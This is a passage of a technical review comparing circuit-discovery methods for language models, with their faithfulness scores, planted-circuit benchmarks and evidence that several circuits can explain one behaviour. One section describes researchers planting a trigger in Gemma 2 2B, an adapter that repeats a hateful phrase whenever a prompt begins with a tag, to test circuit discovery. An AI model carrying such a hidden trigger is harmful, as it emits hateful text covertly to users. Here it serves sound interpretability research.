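A newer method has much higher CPRs. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train one mask for all circuit sizes at once. Every component starts with a score of zero. At each training step, the program picks a random budget k and converts the scores into mask values that add up to k:

mask value = σ(score + c)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the program adjusts c until the total is right. The program then blends each activation according to its mask value as it runs the model, and changes the scores to increase the right answer's lead. A component with a higher score always has a higher mask value, so each smaller circuit is contained in the larger ones.

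This method is less independent of gradient methods than it looks. Arora and colleagues proved that its first training step gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients that weights the middle of the path between the two prompts most heavily. Consistent with the proof, in their tests on whole heads and MLPs, the average CPR with learning switched off was 1.33, almost the same as the 1.31 for a standard gradient method. After 500 training steps, it was 2.06. The mask seems to become a different measurement only as it trains on partly ablated versions of the model.

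The method leads the private leaderboard for edges, with an average CPR of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the next best. A CPR of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR has no upper limit and largely ignores small circuits, so they added a score called compactness, which measures how often the right answer beats the corrupted prompt's answer and gives small circuits more weight. On name completion in GPT-2 small, their method scored higher than EAP-IG on CPR (10.59 against 2.02) but lower on compactness (0.74 against 0.90). When they favoured small budgets during training, compactness rose to 0.96 and CPR was still 10.19.

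The study also compared how the methods rank components, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The new method's rankings differed from those of the low-scoring gradient methods for MLPs but not for attention heads. Its rankings were close to those of exact patching, the stronger gradient methods and other learned masks.

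One possible explanation is that a single gradient predicts the effects of large changes poorly, and replacing a whole MLP's output is often a large change. This would fit the better agreement with methods that average gradients along a path or correct them for nonlinear steps. It remains a hypothesis, because replacing an attention head's output can also be a large change.

Agreement among the strong methods is weaker evidence for their rankings than it may seem. They all use the same corrupted prompts, and keeping only methods that score high on one test tends to select methods that agree.

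Individual heads show why a correlation is not enough. In GPT-2 small, head 6 in layer 9 belongs to Wang and colleagues' name-completion circuit. Learned masks rank it highly, but integrated gradients and even exact patching rank it near the bottom. Head 2 in layer 11 is one of the circuit's backup heads, yet the methods consistently rank it very low. This agreement does not show that Wang and colleagues were wrong, because they found the backup heads by first ablating the regular name movers, which exact patching and gradient methods do not do.

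Arora and colleagues also tested a correction to EAP-IG similar to the one Wu and colleagues derived. For whole heads and MLPs, the corrected and uncorrected versions agreed strongly, with average CPRs of 0.83 and 0.82. The ordering error that Wu and colleagues proved possible may therefore be uncommon at this level of detail.

### Reconciling two circuits

A researcher could settle mismatches between two circuits from one model by listing them and checking them against the source, much as Varshney and colleagues did for the worm. The following example uses invented numbers.

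A model's graph has 30,000 edges. EAP-IG and a learned mask each select 1,500, and 900 edges are in both circuits. The Jaccard overlap is 900/2,100, or 0.43. Two random selections would share

1,500 × 1,500 / 30,000 = 75

edges on average, for an overlap of 0.026. We can correct for chance by asking how much of the possible improvement over 75 the methods achieved:

(900 − 75) / (1,500 − 75) = 0.58

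However, this chance overlap assumes that every edge is equally likely to be selected. Suppose both methods strongly favour the same 3,000 edges, perhaps because they come from the largest components. Two random selections from those 3,000 would share 750 edges, and the corrected overlap would be only (900 − 750) / (1,500 − 750), or 0.20. It is therefore better to calculate the chance overlap separately for each kind of edge, such as edges from MLPs and edges from attention heads.

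Real comparisons also need to account for chance overlap. Seth and colleagues compared each method's top 15 components in GPT-2 small with 15 heads from Wang's circuit. Attribution patching found nine of those heads and ACDC found two. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLPs, so a random list of 15 would contain 1.4 of those heads on average, and ACDC's two are not evidence that it agrees with Wang's circuit. Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's low overlap partly to forcing its list of edges into a fixed number of components.

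Before testing any edges, the researcher should rerun both methods with the same prompts, measure, replacement values and circuit size. Otherwise some mismatches will come from the settings, much as Durbin's and Varshney's tables differed because they followed different counting rules. If the 900 shared edges remain after the rerun, there are 1,200 contested edges, 600 from each method.

The next step is to patch each contested edge exactly on new prompts. With 200 prompts, this takes 240,000 patched runs, compared with six million for the whole graph. The researcher should choose the threshold in advance. If an edge passes when its average effect is more than two standard errors from zero, about 5% of edges with no effect will pass by chance, which could be as many as 60. A threshold of 3.5 standard errors reduces this to fewer than one.

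Patching edges singly is not enough, because one edge may do nothing until another is gone. For two edges A and B, we can calculate

interaction = effect of patching both − effect of patching A − effect of patching B

If patching either of two edges alone has no effect but patching both lowers the logit difference by 0.9, the interaction is 0.9. 1,200 edges form 719,400 possible pairs, so it is more practical to patch all the contested edges that enter the same component together. If a group has an effect, the researcher can split it in half and repeat. A group with no total effect may still contain edges that cancel out, so a few of those are worth splitting too.

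The group tests also make the comparison fairer. Gradient methods estimate the effect of patching one edge, so judging every disagreement by single-edge patches would favour them over learned masks.

The researcher then records a reason for each decision:

| Edge | Selected by | Drop in logit difference, alone | In a group | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Learned mask | 0.00 | 0.90 with B | Keep with B; each can replace the other |
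| B | Learned mask | 0.00 | 0.90 with A | Keep with A |
| C | EAP-IG | 0.30 | 0.31 | Keep; it has an effect by itself |
| D | EAP-IG | 0.00 | 0.00 | Drop; the estimate was wrong on these prompts |
| E | EAP-IG | −0.25 | −0.24 | Keep to explain the model, though it reduces performance |
| F | Learned mask | 0.02, with an error of 0.02 | 0.02 | Unresolved; test more prompts |

Suppose the researcher keeps 550 of the 1,200 edges that only one method selected, drops 500 and lists the other 150 as unresolved. The reconciled circuit then has 1,450 edges. Keeping every edge that either method selected would have given 2,100 edges, and keeping only the shared ones would have given 900, but neither rule would have shown which edges were mistakes.

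The 900 shared edges also need checking, because both methods used the same prompts. If ten of a random sample of 100 have no effect alone or in groups, about 90 of the 900 probably do not belong in the circuit. The researcher can also sample the 27,900 edges that neither method selected. If five out of 1,000 have a clear effect, both methods have probably missed about 140 edges. This is an advantage over the worm, where biologists could only estimate how many synapses two annotators had both missed.

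### Why the model cannot settle every dispute

Rechecking connections takes much less time in a model than in micrographs. ACDC's running time on GPT-2 small suggests that testing 1,200 edges in that model would take minutes, whereas retracing a worm took weeks or months. Anyone with the model and the prompts can repeat the test, and the model doesn't deteriorate as tissue does.

Unlike a synapse, a contested edge in a circuit may be present under one kind of ablation and absent under another. Even exact patching can run in two directions. Researchers can replace one component's activation in the original run, or restore its original activation in the corrupted run. When Arora and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads and MLPs for name completion, replacing activations gave a CPR of 1.55, while restoring them gave only 0.33. Restoring one component may do little while the others it works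 with remain corrupted.

The replacement value matters just as much. Mueller and colleagues ran attribution patching on the same task with three kinds of replacement, then tested all the circuits with values from corrupted prompts. The CMD was 0.03 when discovery had also used corrupted prompts, 0.29 when it had used averages and 0.30 when it had used constants chosen to do as little damage as possible. They expected the first circuit to score best because its discovery and testing used the same kind of replacement, so the difference does not show that the other two circuits were wrong.

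Seth and colleagues instead kept each method's circuit fixed and changed the test. Their faithfulness results for GPT-2 small were:

| Method | Values from corrupted prompts | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| EAP-GP, which follows a curved path between prompts | 1.000 | 0.217 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.894 | 1.000 |
| Learned mask (IBCircuit) | 0.490 | 0.709 |
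| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 |

EAP-GP ties for first place in one column and comes fifth in the other, while contextual decomposition moves from fourth to first. Arora and colleagues saw a similar change in their tests, where gradient methods that did well with corrupted prompts did much worse with zeros.

Even when scores are high in both columns, two methods can find circuits that reproduce the behaviour well but disagree about the most important parts. Of contextual decomposition's top 15 components, 12 were MLPs and none were among the 15 heads in Wang's circuit.

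The record of each contested edge should therefore include both the decision and the ablation used. If replacing edge C's activation with one from a corrupted prompt has an effect, but replacing it with an average does not, the researcher should report both results. The edge may carry information that distinguishes the original prompt from the corrupted one but makes little difference when replaced with an average. Deleting the edge would discard a real effect, and listing it without the ablation would make the claim about the circuit too broad.

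## Tests on networks whose circuit is known

Two discovery methods can agree on hundreds of edges and both be wrong about some of them. Measuring how often this happens requires a network whose circuit is known in advance. Worm biologists have no animal of known wiring to score a reconstruction against, and labelled synapses let them check only a few chosen pairs of cells.

Researchers often use Wang and colleagues' name-completion circuit as an answer key, but it is incomplete. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) replaced the activation of each part of GPT-2 small with its activation on another prompt. Some parts outside the circuit had a larger effect than some parts inside it. Replacing the first MLP's activation changed 99.9% of the answers, but Wang and colleagues did not study this MLP, so it is missing from the answer key. A method that selects it would be marked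 wrong, even though the choice is probably correct.

The alternative is to plant a circuit, which means building or training it into a network on purpose.

### A program turned into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. Others select certain positions and average a value over them, as an attention head does.

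One example calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The program has three steps:

1. Mark each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it is not.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

Tracr builds a graph of these operations and finds the values each can take. It then turns each operation into an MLP or an attention head, assigns these to layers, gives every variable its own part of the residual stream and writes out the weights. The finished model alternates two attention layers with two MLPs. The first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing. For the input "x a c x", the first MLP writes the marks 1, 0, 0, 1, and the second attention layer writes the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

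If we count the input and the output as nodes, the model has six nodes and 15 possible edges. The program tells us that only four are real:

| Edge | What it carries |
|---|---|
| Input to first MLP | Which tokens are "x" |
| Input to second attention layer | The position of each token |
| First MLP to second attention layer | The marks |
| Second attention layer to output | The fractions |

Even exact patching would miss the edge that carries the token positions. If the corrupted prompt is "a x c a", it has the same length as the original, so the positions are the same and patching that edge has no effect. Replacing the edge's activation with zeros shows that it matters, because the attention layer would then average over all four tokens and the start-of-text marker, and the output would be 2/5 everywhere.

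A common accuracy score for such tests is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real edge gets a higher score than a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5 on average. Here there are 4 × 11 = 44 pairs to compare. If we rank edges by the size of their effect, three real edges beat all 11 others and the fourth ties with them, so exact patching scores

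(3 × 11 + 11 × 0.5) / 44 = 0.875

A gradient method with the same corrupted prompt would also give the position edge a score of zero, so the two methods would agree on a wrong score.

### Training a network to follow the program

Tracr's models are unusual in that most of their weights are zero and no two variables share a dimension. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing the residual stream, but a compressed model for sorting numbers no longer followed its program exactly. It sorted almost perfectly but seemed to store each token's target position as a single number, whereas the original used a separate dimension for each possible position. Good performance therefore doesn't guarantee that a compressed model still uses the planted circuit.

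Gupta and colleagues instead trained new transformers to match Tracr models internally. They assigned each part of the program to a part of the new network, and training then had three goals:

- The network should give the right answers.
- Swapping an assigned part's activation for its activation on another input should have the same effect as the matching swap in the Tracr model.
- Swapping an unassigned part's activation should have no effect.

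Gupta and colleagues added the third goal. Without it, networks passed the first two tests while unassigned parts still influenced the output. Their benchmark, InterpBench, has 86 networks. One follows a simplified name-completion circuit, and the rest follow Tracr programs. They added attention heads that the programs do not need, so that a discovery method has something to reject.

Parts not assigned to the planted circuit have little effect on the output when swapped, but they can have a large effect under other ablations. In the retrained version of the "x"-counting model, swapping an unassigned part changed at most 9% of the outputs, but setting one unassigned head to zero changed about 42%. In another network, zeroing the median unassigned part changed 75%. Such parts may supply a constant value that later parts rely on. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may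 not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

Individual edges are less certain than nodes because the training swaps whole heads and MLPs. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that keeping only the edges listed in the benchmark can remove contributions that the planted nodes normally make, so they kept every outgoing edge of each planted node. Scoring a circuit against the listed edges may therefore count some working edges as mistakes.

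### Accuracy and faithfulness

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of the Tracr-based networks. ACDC did best overall, and EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from it. Plain attribution patching did poorly, perhaps because the networks had very small gradients. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training the networks to pass every swap test may have made the gradients small. If so, the poor result is partly due to how the circuits were planted.

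For the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues trained their own small network on the simplified name-completion circuit. The table compares AUROC on that network with CMD on name completion in two ordinary models. CMD is the distance from the full model's behaviour. A higher AUROC and a lower CMD are better.

| Method | AUROC, planted circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
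| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching, averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching, learned constants | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, corrupted prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, blending prompts | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Node attribution, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
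| Random order | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Node attribution | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

The rankings by accuracy and by faithfulness match only partly. Leaving out the random order, their Spearman correlation is about 0.65 for Qwen but roughly zero for GPT-2 small. Exact patching has the best CMD on GPT-2 small but the worst AUROC on the planted circuit. Exact patching used fewer prompts, but this is unlikely to explain its low AUROC, because the added noise would tend to move the score towards 0.5, not down to 0.28.

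On the planted circuit, attribution patching did slightly better with averages or learned constants than with corrupted prompts. The order was the opposite for faithfulness on GPT-2 small. This supports the suspicion that the faithfulness test favoured circuits found with the same replacement values that the test used. However, the AUROC scores here come from a single network, and the random order's score differed from its expected value by 0.06, so the small differences near the top of the table mean little.

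Geng and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly, without a discovery method. They took planted circuits from ten InterpBench networks and swapped some edges for others to make altered circuits of the same size. Using resample ablation, they checked which circuits reproduced the full model's answers on new prompts. In one network, the altered circuit scored better than the planted one on faithfulness under zero ablation in 72% of pairs. In those pairs, the altered circuit matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the planted circuit, on average.

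When faithfulness also used resample ablation, it wrongly ranked a rival above the planted circuit in at most 9% of pairs in any network, and the average loss was below half a point. This comparison favours resample ablation, since Gupta and colleagues had trained the networks on similar swaps and the final check used them too. Still, it shows that an unsuitable ablation can give a much worse circuit a higher faithfulness score.

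### Planted circuits in larger models

InterpBench networks are small, and each performs only one task. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) planted a behaviour in Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary language model. They trained an adapter, a set of extra weights attached to the model, to follow instructions and also to repeat a hateful phrase whenever a prompt began with a certain tag. The adapter had 4,032 units, and training on the tagged examples could change only a chosen group of them.

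The researchers then searched for the smallest set of units that passed two tests. Removing the set had to stop the behaviour completely, and keeping only that set had to preserve it. The results were:

| Units in the planted group | Share of all units | Share of the discovered circuit inside the group |
|---|---|---|
| 504 | 12.5% | 98% |
| 252 | 6.2% | 80% |
| 126 | 3.1% | 39% |
| 63 | 1.6% | 42% |

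The last column gives medians for two or three adapters. Individual results varied widely, from 57% to 100% for the largest group. All the medians are far above chance, while adapters trained without the restriction overlapped with the same units only at chance level.

A discovered circuit may include units outside the planted group without being wrong. Removing the planted group stopped the behaviour on all 4,000 test prompts, so the behaviour depended on that group. But the discovered circuits also passed both tests, even those with many units outside the group. Planting the behaviour this way therefore establishes where it must be, but doesn't single out one set of units as the correct circuit.

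Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, tested a method with very different assumptions. It uses regression to predict each component's activation from those of earlier components and keeps the strongest links, without ablation. On InterpBench, correcting its circuits to match the planted ones would take about as many edge additions and removals as correcting those from attribution patching and EAP-IG.

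These totals don't show whether the methods make the same mistakes. Two circuits with ten errors each may be identical, in which case comparing them would not expose any errors. They may also differ by as many as 20 edges, in which case every error would show up as a disagreement.

### Does agreement predict correctness?

No published study seems to have measured how the accuracy of a circuit's edges changes with the number of methods that choose them. Arad and colleagues report no score on the planted circuit for any entry in the workshop competition, so we don't know whether the combined methods found more of the right edges.

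*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) counts how often each edge survives when the settings for pruning an attribution graph change. The circuit of edges that survived every setting was about 40 times smaller than the circuit of edges that survived at least one. Activation patching confirmed that these consensus circuits affected the output. But all the versions came from one graph, and the tests used ordinary models, whose true circuits are unknown, so Parekh could not measure what share of the surviving edges was correct.

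Research on causal discovery, which tries to infer from data which variables influence each other, offers a rough comparison. *CauTion* (2026) reports that a consensus was right 92.7% to 100% of the time on six graphs with known answers. Such figures can overstate how well the methods work, because most pairs of variables in a sparse graph have no link, and agreeing on that is easy. In the graph with the lowest accuracy, the consensus covered 465 of 496 pairs and was wrong about roughly 34 of them. Someone who checked only the 31 disputed pairs would have missed more than half of the errors, even if every disputed pair had one.

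The equivalent experiment for circuits would be straightforward. A researcher would run several methods on many planted circuits, group the edges by how many methods included them, and plot the share of real edges in each group. InterpBench's networks are public, and they are small enough that the experiment would take little compute.

An invented example shows what the plot could reveal. Suppose 5% of a network's edges are real, and each of four methods selects 70% of the real edges and 3% of the others. In the middle column below, the methods choose independently. In the last column, they all make the same choice, right or wrong, on a random half of the edges and choose independently on the rest.

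| Methods that chose the edge | Real edges, independent choices | Real edges, half of choices shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 4 | Over 99.9% | 62% |

When the methods share choices, the edges that all four chose are less reliable than those that only three chose. This is because the unanimous group contains all the shared mistakes, while the methods can only disagree on edges they judged independently. Real results would probably be less extreme, but if reliability levelled off well below 100% as more methods agreed, that would be a clear sign of shared errors. If all four methods chose 900 edges and only 62% were real, about 340 would be wrong.

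The choice of methods matters as much as their number. The researcher should fix the circuit size beforehand and plot methods that use the same corrupted prompts separately from those that use different contrasts. Separate curves for edges from MLPs and from attention heads would show whether the methods agree only because they favor large components. Counting the real edges that no method chose, such as the position edge in the "x"-counting model, would also be useful.

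The resulting curve might not apply to ordinary language models. Planted circuits may be easier to find because each network does only one job, so methods could agree on the right edges more often than they would in ordinary models. The small gradients in InterpBench could have the opposite effect by making several gradient methods fail together. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models a "minimum bar", but warn that some methods may depend on features that only real models have. Repeating the experiment on planted adapters like those in Gemma would help show whether the curve holds in a larger model, at least for whether the chosen units are in the right place.

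## Behaviours that more than one circuit explains

In an ordinary model, two different circuits may each reproduce the same behaviour, so whether an edge belongs to the circuit can depend on which circuit is meant. A vote among annotators makes sense for synapses because each one either exists or doesn't, and tests on planted circuits likewise assume that one circuit is correct.

### Two routes to one output

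Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a simple example with three components. Only C connects to the output, and C needs a correct signal from either A or B. They compare this with a circuit in which C needs both:

| Test | C needs A or B | C needs A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt A alone in the original run | No change | The right output disappears |
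| Restore A alone in the corrupted run | The right output returns | No change |

The same results hold for B. In the "or" circuit, a researcher who corrupts one component at a time will find neither A nor B, while one who restores them one at a time will find both. Both results are correct because corrupting a component tests whether it is necessary, while restoring it tests whether it is sufficient.

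Real backups usually compensate only partly. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components compensated for about 70% of the loss, so ablating the main component still had a visible effect.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, worked out how discovery methods behave when either of two edges, A or B, is enough to sustain the output. If ACDC tests A first, it permanently removes A because B still sustains the output. It then keeps B, because the output now depends on it. If ACDC tests B first, it keeps A instead. A learned mask also tends to keep one of the two, depending on its starting values. Attribution patching scores each edge while the other is intact, so it finds neither.

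The smallest fully faithful circuit contains just one edge from each "or", and any one works. A benchmark that rewards small, faithful circuits therefore rewards leaving out the alternatives.

Chen, Yang and colleagues propose running both the corrupting and restoring procedures and comparing the results. Edges found only by corrupting belong to an "and", edges found only by restoring belong to an "or", and edges found both ways have effects that add up. In GPT-2 small, removing one of the "or" edges had little effect, as expected. The combined procedure also gave more repeatable circuits. For name-completion circuits of 1,000 edges, two learned masks trained by corrupting alone differed by an average of about 90 more edges than two trained both ways.

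However, the sorting depends on where the researcher sets the two cutoffs. An edge that barely misses one list will look like part of an "or" or an "and" even if its effect only adds to the effects of the other edges.

### Where a vote goes wrong

Suppose that any one of three parallel paths is enough to produce a behaviour, and that each run of a discovery method returns one of them. If three runs return three different paths, a two-out-of-three vote keeps none of them and produces an empty circuit, even though every run was right. This happens 22% of the time with three equally likely paths and 72% of the time with ten. The formula for annotators' votes does not apply here because the runs have made no errors for the vote to remove.

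When paths share edges, a vote can also produce a circuit that does not connect:

| Run | Path returned |
|---|---|
| 1 | Input → A → C → output |
| 2 | Input → A → D → output |
| 3 | Input → B → C → output |

Only the edges from input to A and from C to output have two votes. Nothing joins A to C, so the voted circuit cannot carry a signal from input to output, even though each of the three original circuits can.

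### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for alternative explanations in networks small enough to check exhaustively in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and its task was XOR, which means answering 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking separately for each of the two input combinations that should give 1.

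In the first of two strategies, the researchers ran subgraphs of the network by themselves and kept the 85 that made no mistakes. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

For the second strategy, the researchers started with two formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. A match had to pass a swap test. When they replaced the neurons' activations with those from another input, the output had to change exactly as the formula predicted, for every pair of inputs. They found 159 matches, at least one for each formula.

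The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one interpretation. These counts are underestimates because the search covered only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network.

The totals exaggerate the disagreement in another way. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. Many differ only in how they label a gate for a combination of signals it never receives. Only six remain if we treat interpretations as the same when they give every neuron the same value on all four possible inputs. That still leaves more than one interpretation, but the number of real alternatives may be far smaller than the totals.

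Méloux and colleagues conclude that the usual criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation. Choosing the smallest circuit does not solve the problem, because an explanation with one more node than another is not necessarily wrong.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider a practical reply to their own result, which is that an explanation may be good enough if it helps us predict and control the model. Similarly, in physics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

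This reply works well for prediction but less well for control. If a behaviour has two routes, a circuit that contains one of them is enough to restore the behaviour in a corrupted run. But ablating that route does not stop the behaviour, because the other route is still intact, so anyone who wants to remove the behaviour needs to know all its routes.

A second reply is that the behaviour of large language models may have fewer alternative explanations, because the models have to do so many things at once. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this. When they trained small networks to compute more logic gates at the same time, the number of explanations fell, although the trend was no longer significant beyond four gates. But size alone did not remove the problem, since a larger network they trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few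 layers.

Another response is to accept that there will be several interpretations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that changing the level of abstraction changes the interpretation, and therefore develops a way to define when interpretations are equivalent. Differences in level explain why a detailed account and a summary can both be right, but Méloux and colleagues fixed the level in advance and still found alternatives.

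### Two circuits with few edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for alternative circuits. They trained a mask to find a circuit for name completion, then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each chose the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. They shared 96 edges, a Jaccard overlap of 0.04. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46.

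This does not mean that the circuits are independent routes, like A and B in the "or" example. When the researchers removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing between the two names, even though 1,193 edges of the second circuit remained. An independent route should have kept working. Perhaps both circuits need some of the 96 edges they share, or other parts of the damaged model interfered with the second circuit.

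In 20 runs without the penalty, the circuits shared only 20 edges. With the penalty they shared 11, but those 11 edges alone were over 90% accurate. Even a chain of three edges, from the input through the first MLP and head 7 in layer 10 to the output, was 86.7% accurate.

Wang and colleagues found that this head lowers the scores of names it attends to. With most of its inputs set to zero, it probably attends to all earlier words about equally, and would then suppress "John" more than "Mary" simply because "John" appears twice. If so, the chain gives the right answer without using the head's attention pattern from the full model.

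Removing any one of the three edges from the full model reduced accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. When Chen, Jin and colleagues excluded all three from the search, they found no circuit that was more than 80% accurate on the whole dataset. But when they split the prompts by the order of the names, they found good circuits without those edges for each half. The three-edge core therefore seemed essential only for the mixed dataset.

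### Alternatives without a backup

Different sets of components can also have the same effect simply because their contributions add up. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested this in three small language models. One question about *The Lion King* required the model to identify Simba before it could give the answer, Scar. Yavuz ran the model on a prompt asking for the film's main character and copied the activations of 12 selected neurons into the run on the original question. The model then answered "Simba".

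Yavuz repeated this with other two-step questions and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. The full group reversed the model's preference in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it alone.

The neurons' effects were nearly additive, which may explain much of this. Suppose that six neurons can each reduce the right answer's lead by 1. If the lead is 2.5, any three of them will reverse it. There are 20 such trios, and some pairs of trios have no neurons in common. If the lead is 4.5, five neurons are needed, so any two sufficient sets must overlap. Yavuz saw a similar pattern. Of the 15 cases with a lead below 4, 13 had separate alternatives, compared with four of the 13 cases with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation.

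In such a case, a list of each neuron's contribution is more informative than any of the sufficient sets.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model had to continue with the target. In the corrupted prompts, random words replaced the repeated ones.

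The researchers divided the words into four bands by how often they appeared in Pythia's training text, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts for each condition. Across five models and five conditions, this produced 75 circuits.

Circuits found for rare and common words differed only slightly more than circuits found by repeating the search within one word-frequency band. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37, compared with 0.39 for circuits from the same band. Across the five models, this difference ranged from 0.013 to 0.032, so the low overlap between bands is weak evidence that the models use different circuits for rare and common words.

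They then tested what the differing edges did. They started with a strict core, the edges found in all five conditions, and added the edges found only in one band. If those edges did something special for that band, they should have helped it much more than the others:

| Model | Accuracy of strict core, as a share of the full circuit's | Gain on the edges' own band (points) | Gain on other bands (points) |
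|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 71% | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| 160M | 67% | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| 410M | 53% | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| 1B | 45% | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| 1.4B | 14% | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Edges that seemed specific to one band helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. The same number of random edges added only one to three points. Band-specific edges were also unstable. About 1% of them appeared in all three runs for their band, compared with 57% to 82% of the strict core's edges.

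Whole circuits transferred less evenly. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits found with common words were 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for common words.

The strict core performed poorly in the largest model, but a looser core, made up of edges found in at least three of the five conditions, recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in the four models above 70 million parameters.

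So a majority vote can work even when many circuits are valid, if the search usually finds the same route. If each run has a 90% chance of including an edge, it will appear in all five conditions 59% of the time, but in at least three of them 99% of the time. It would appear in all 20 of Chen, Jin and colleagues' circuits only 12% of the time, which may partly explain why those circuits had so little in common. The vote fails when no route is clearly the most common, so researchers need to test the resulting circuit as a whole.

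### Do the circuits work in the same way?

Two circuits can be equally accurate but use different mechanisms, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran interchange tests. They copied the residual stream at the last word of a prompt in one band into a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within a band.

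However, these figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models and a late layer in the other two. The residual stream may already contain the answer by then. The tests are good evidence that the model represents the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but weaker evidence of how it computed the answer.

Circuits from repeated runs also performed about as well on each other's prompts as on their own. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs for a band. Across the models, a circuit's average accuracy on another run's prompts was 99.0% to 101.7% of its accuracy on its own prompts. The researchers suggest that ACDC picks from a class of valid subgraphs on each run.

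In the four larger models, pairs of circuits also agreed on whether they got a particular prompt right in 78% to 93% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it appears. If two circuits are each 88% accurate and make unrelated mistakes, they will agree on

0.88² + 0.12² = 0.79

or 79% of prompts. At 96% accuracy, they will agree on 92%. The average accuracies in these models ranged from 88% to 96%, so the reported agreement is about what unrelated mistakes would produce.

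A control experiment provides better support. The researchers trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorized answer, depending on the first token. In six of the models, direct ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLPs. The same tests then correctly distinguished the two rules. Repeated circuits for one rule had an overlap of 0.79 and worked on each other's prompts, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21 and their distinctive edges did not help with the other rule. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least when they are this clearly separated.

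A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave results similar to those for the copying task. Edges specific to one band again helped the other bands almost as much as their own, and the majority core recovered nearly all of the circuits' performance.

A less strict test would hide many of these differences. Researchers often keep every outgoing edge of each component in a circuit, rather than only the selected ones. Doing this raised the strict core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, which made an incomplete circuit look almost complete.

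Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons for the variation: the search may be unstable, several small subgraphs may be equally good, or the model may contain several independent routes. Their results support the first two but do not establish the third. To establish that the routes are independent, a researcher would need to ablate several of the circuits separately and together.

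### Two kinds of core

Brittin and colleagues also identified the worm's core by looking for connections that recur, but recurrence means something different in the two cases:

| | Worm wiring | Neural network circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Core item | A connection that most animals have | An edge that most runs select in one model |
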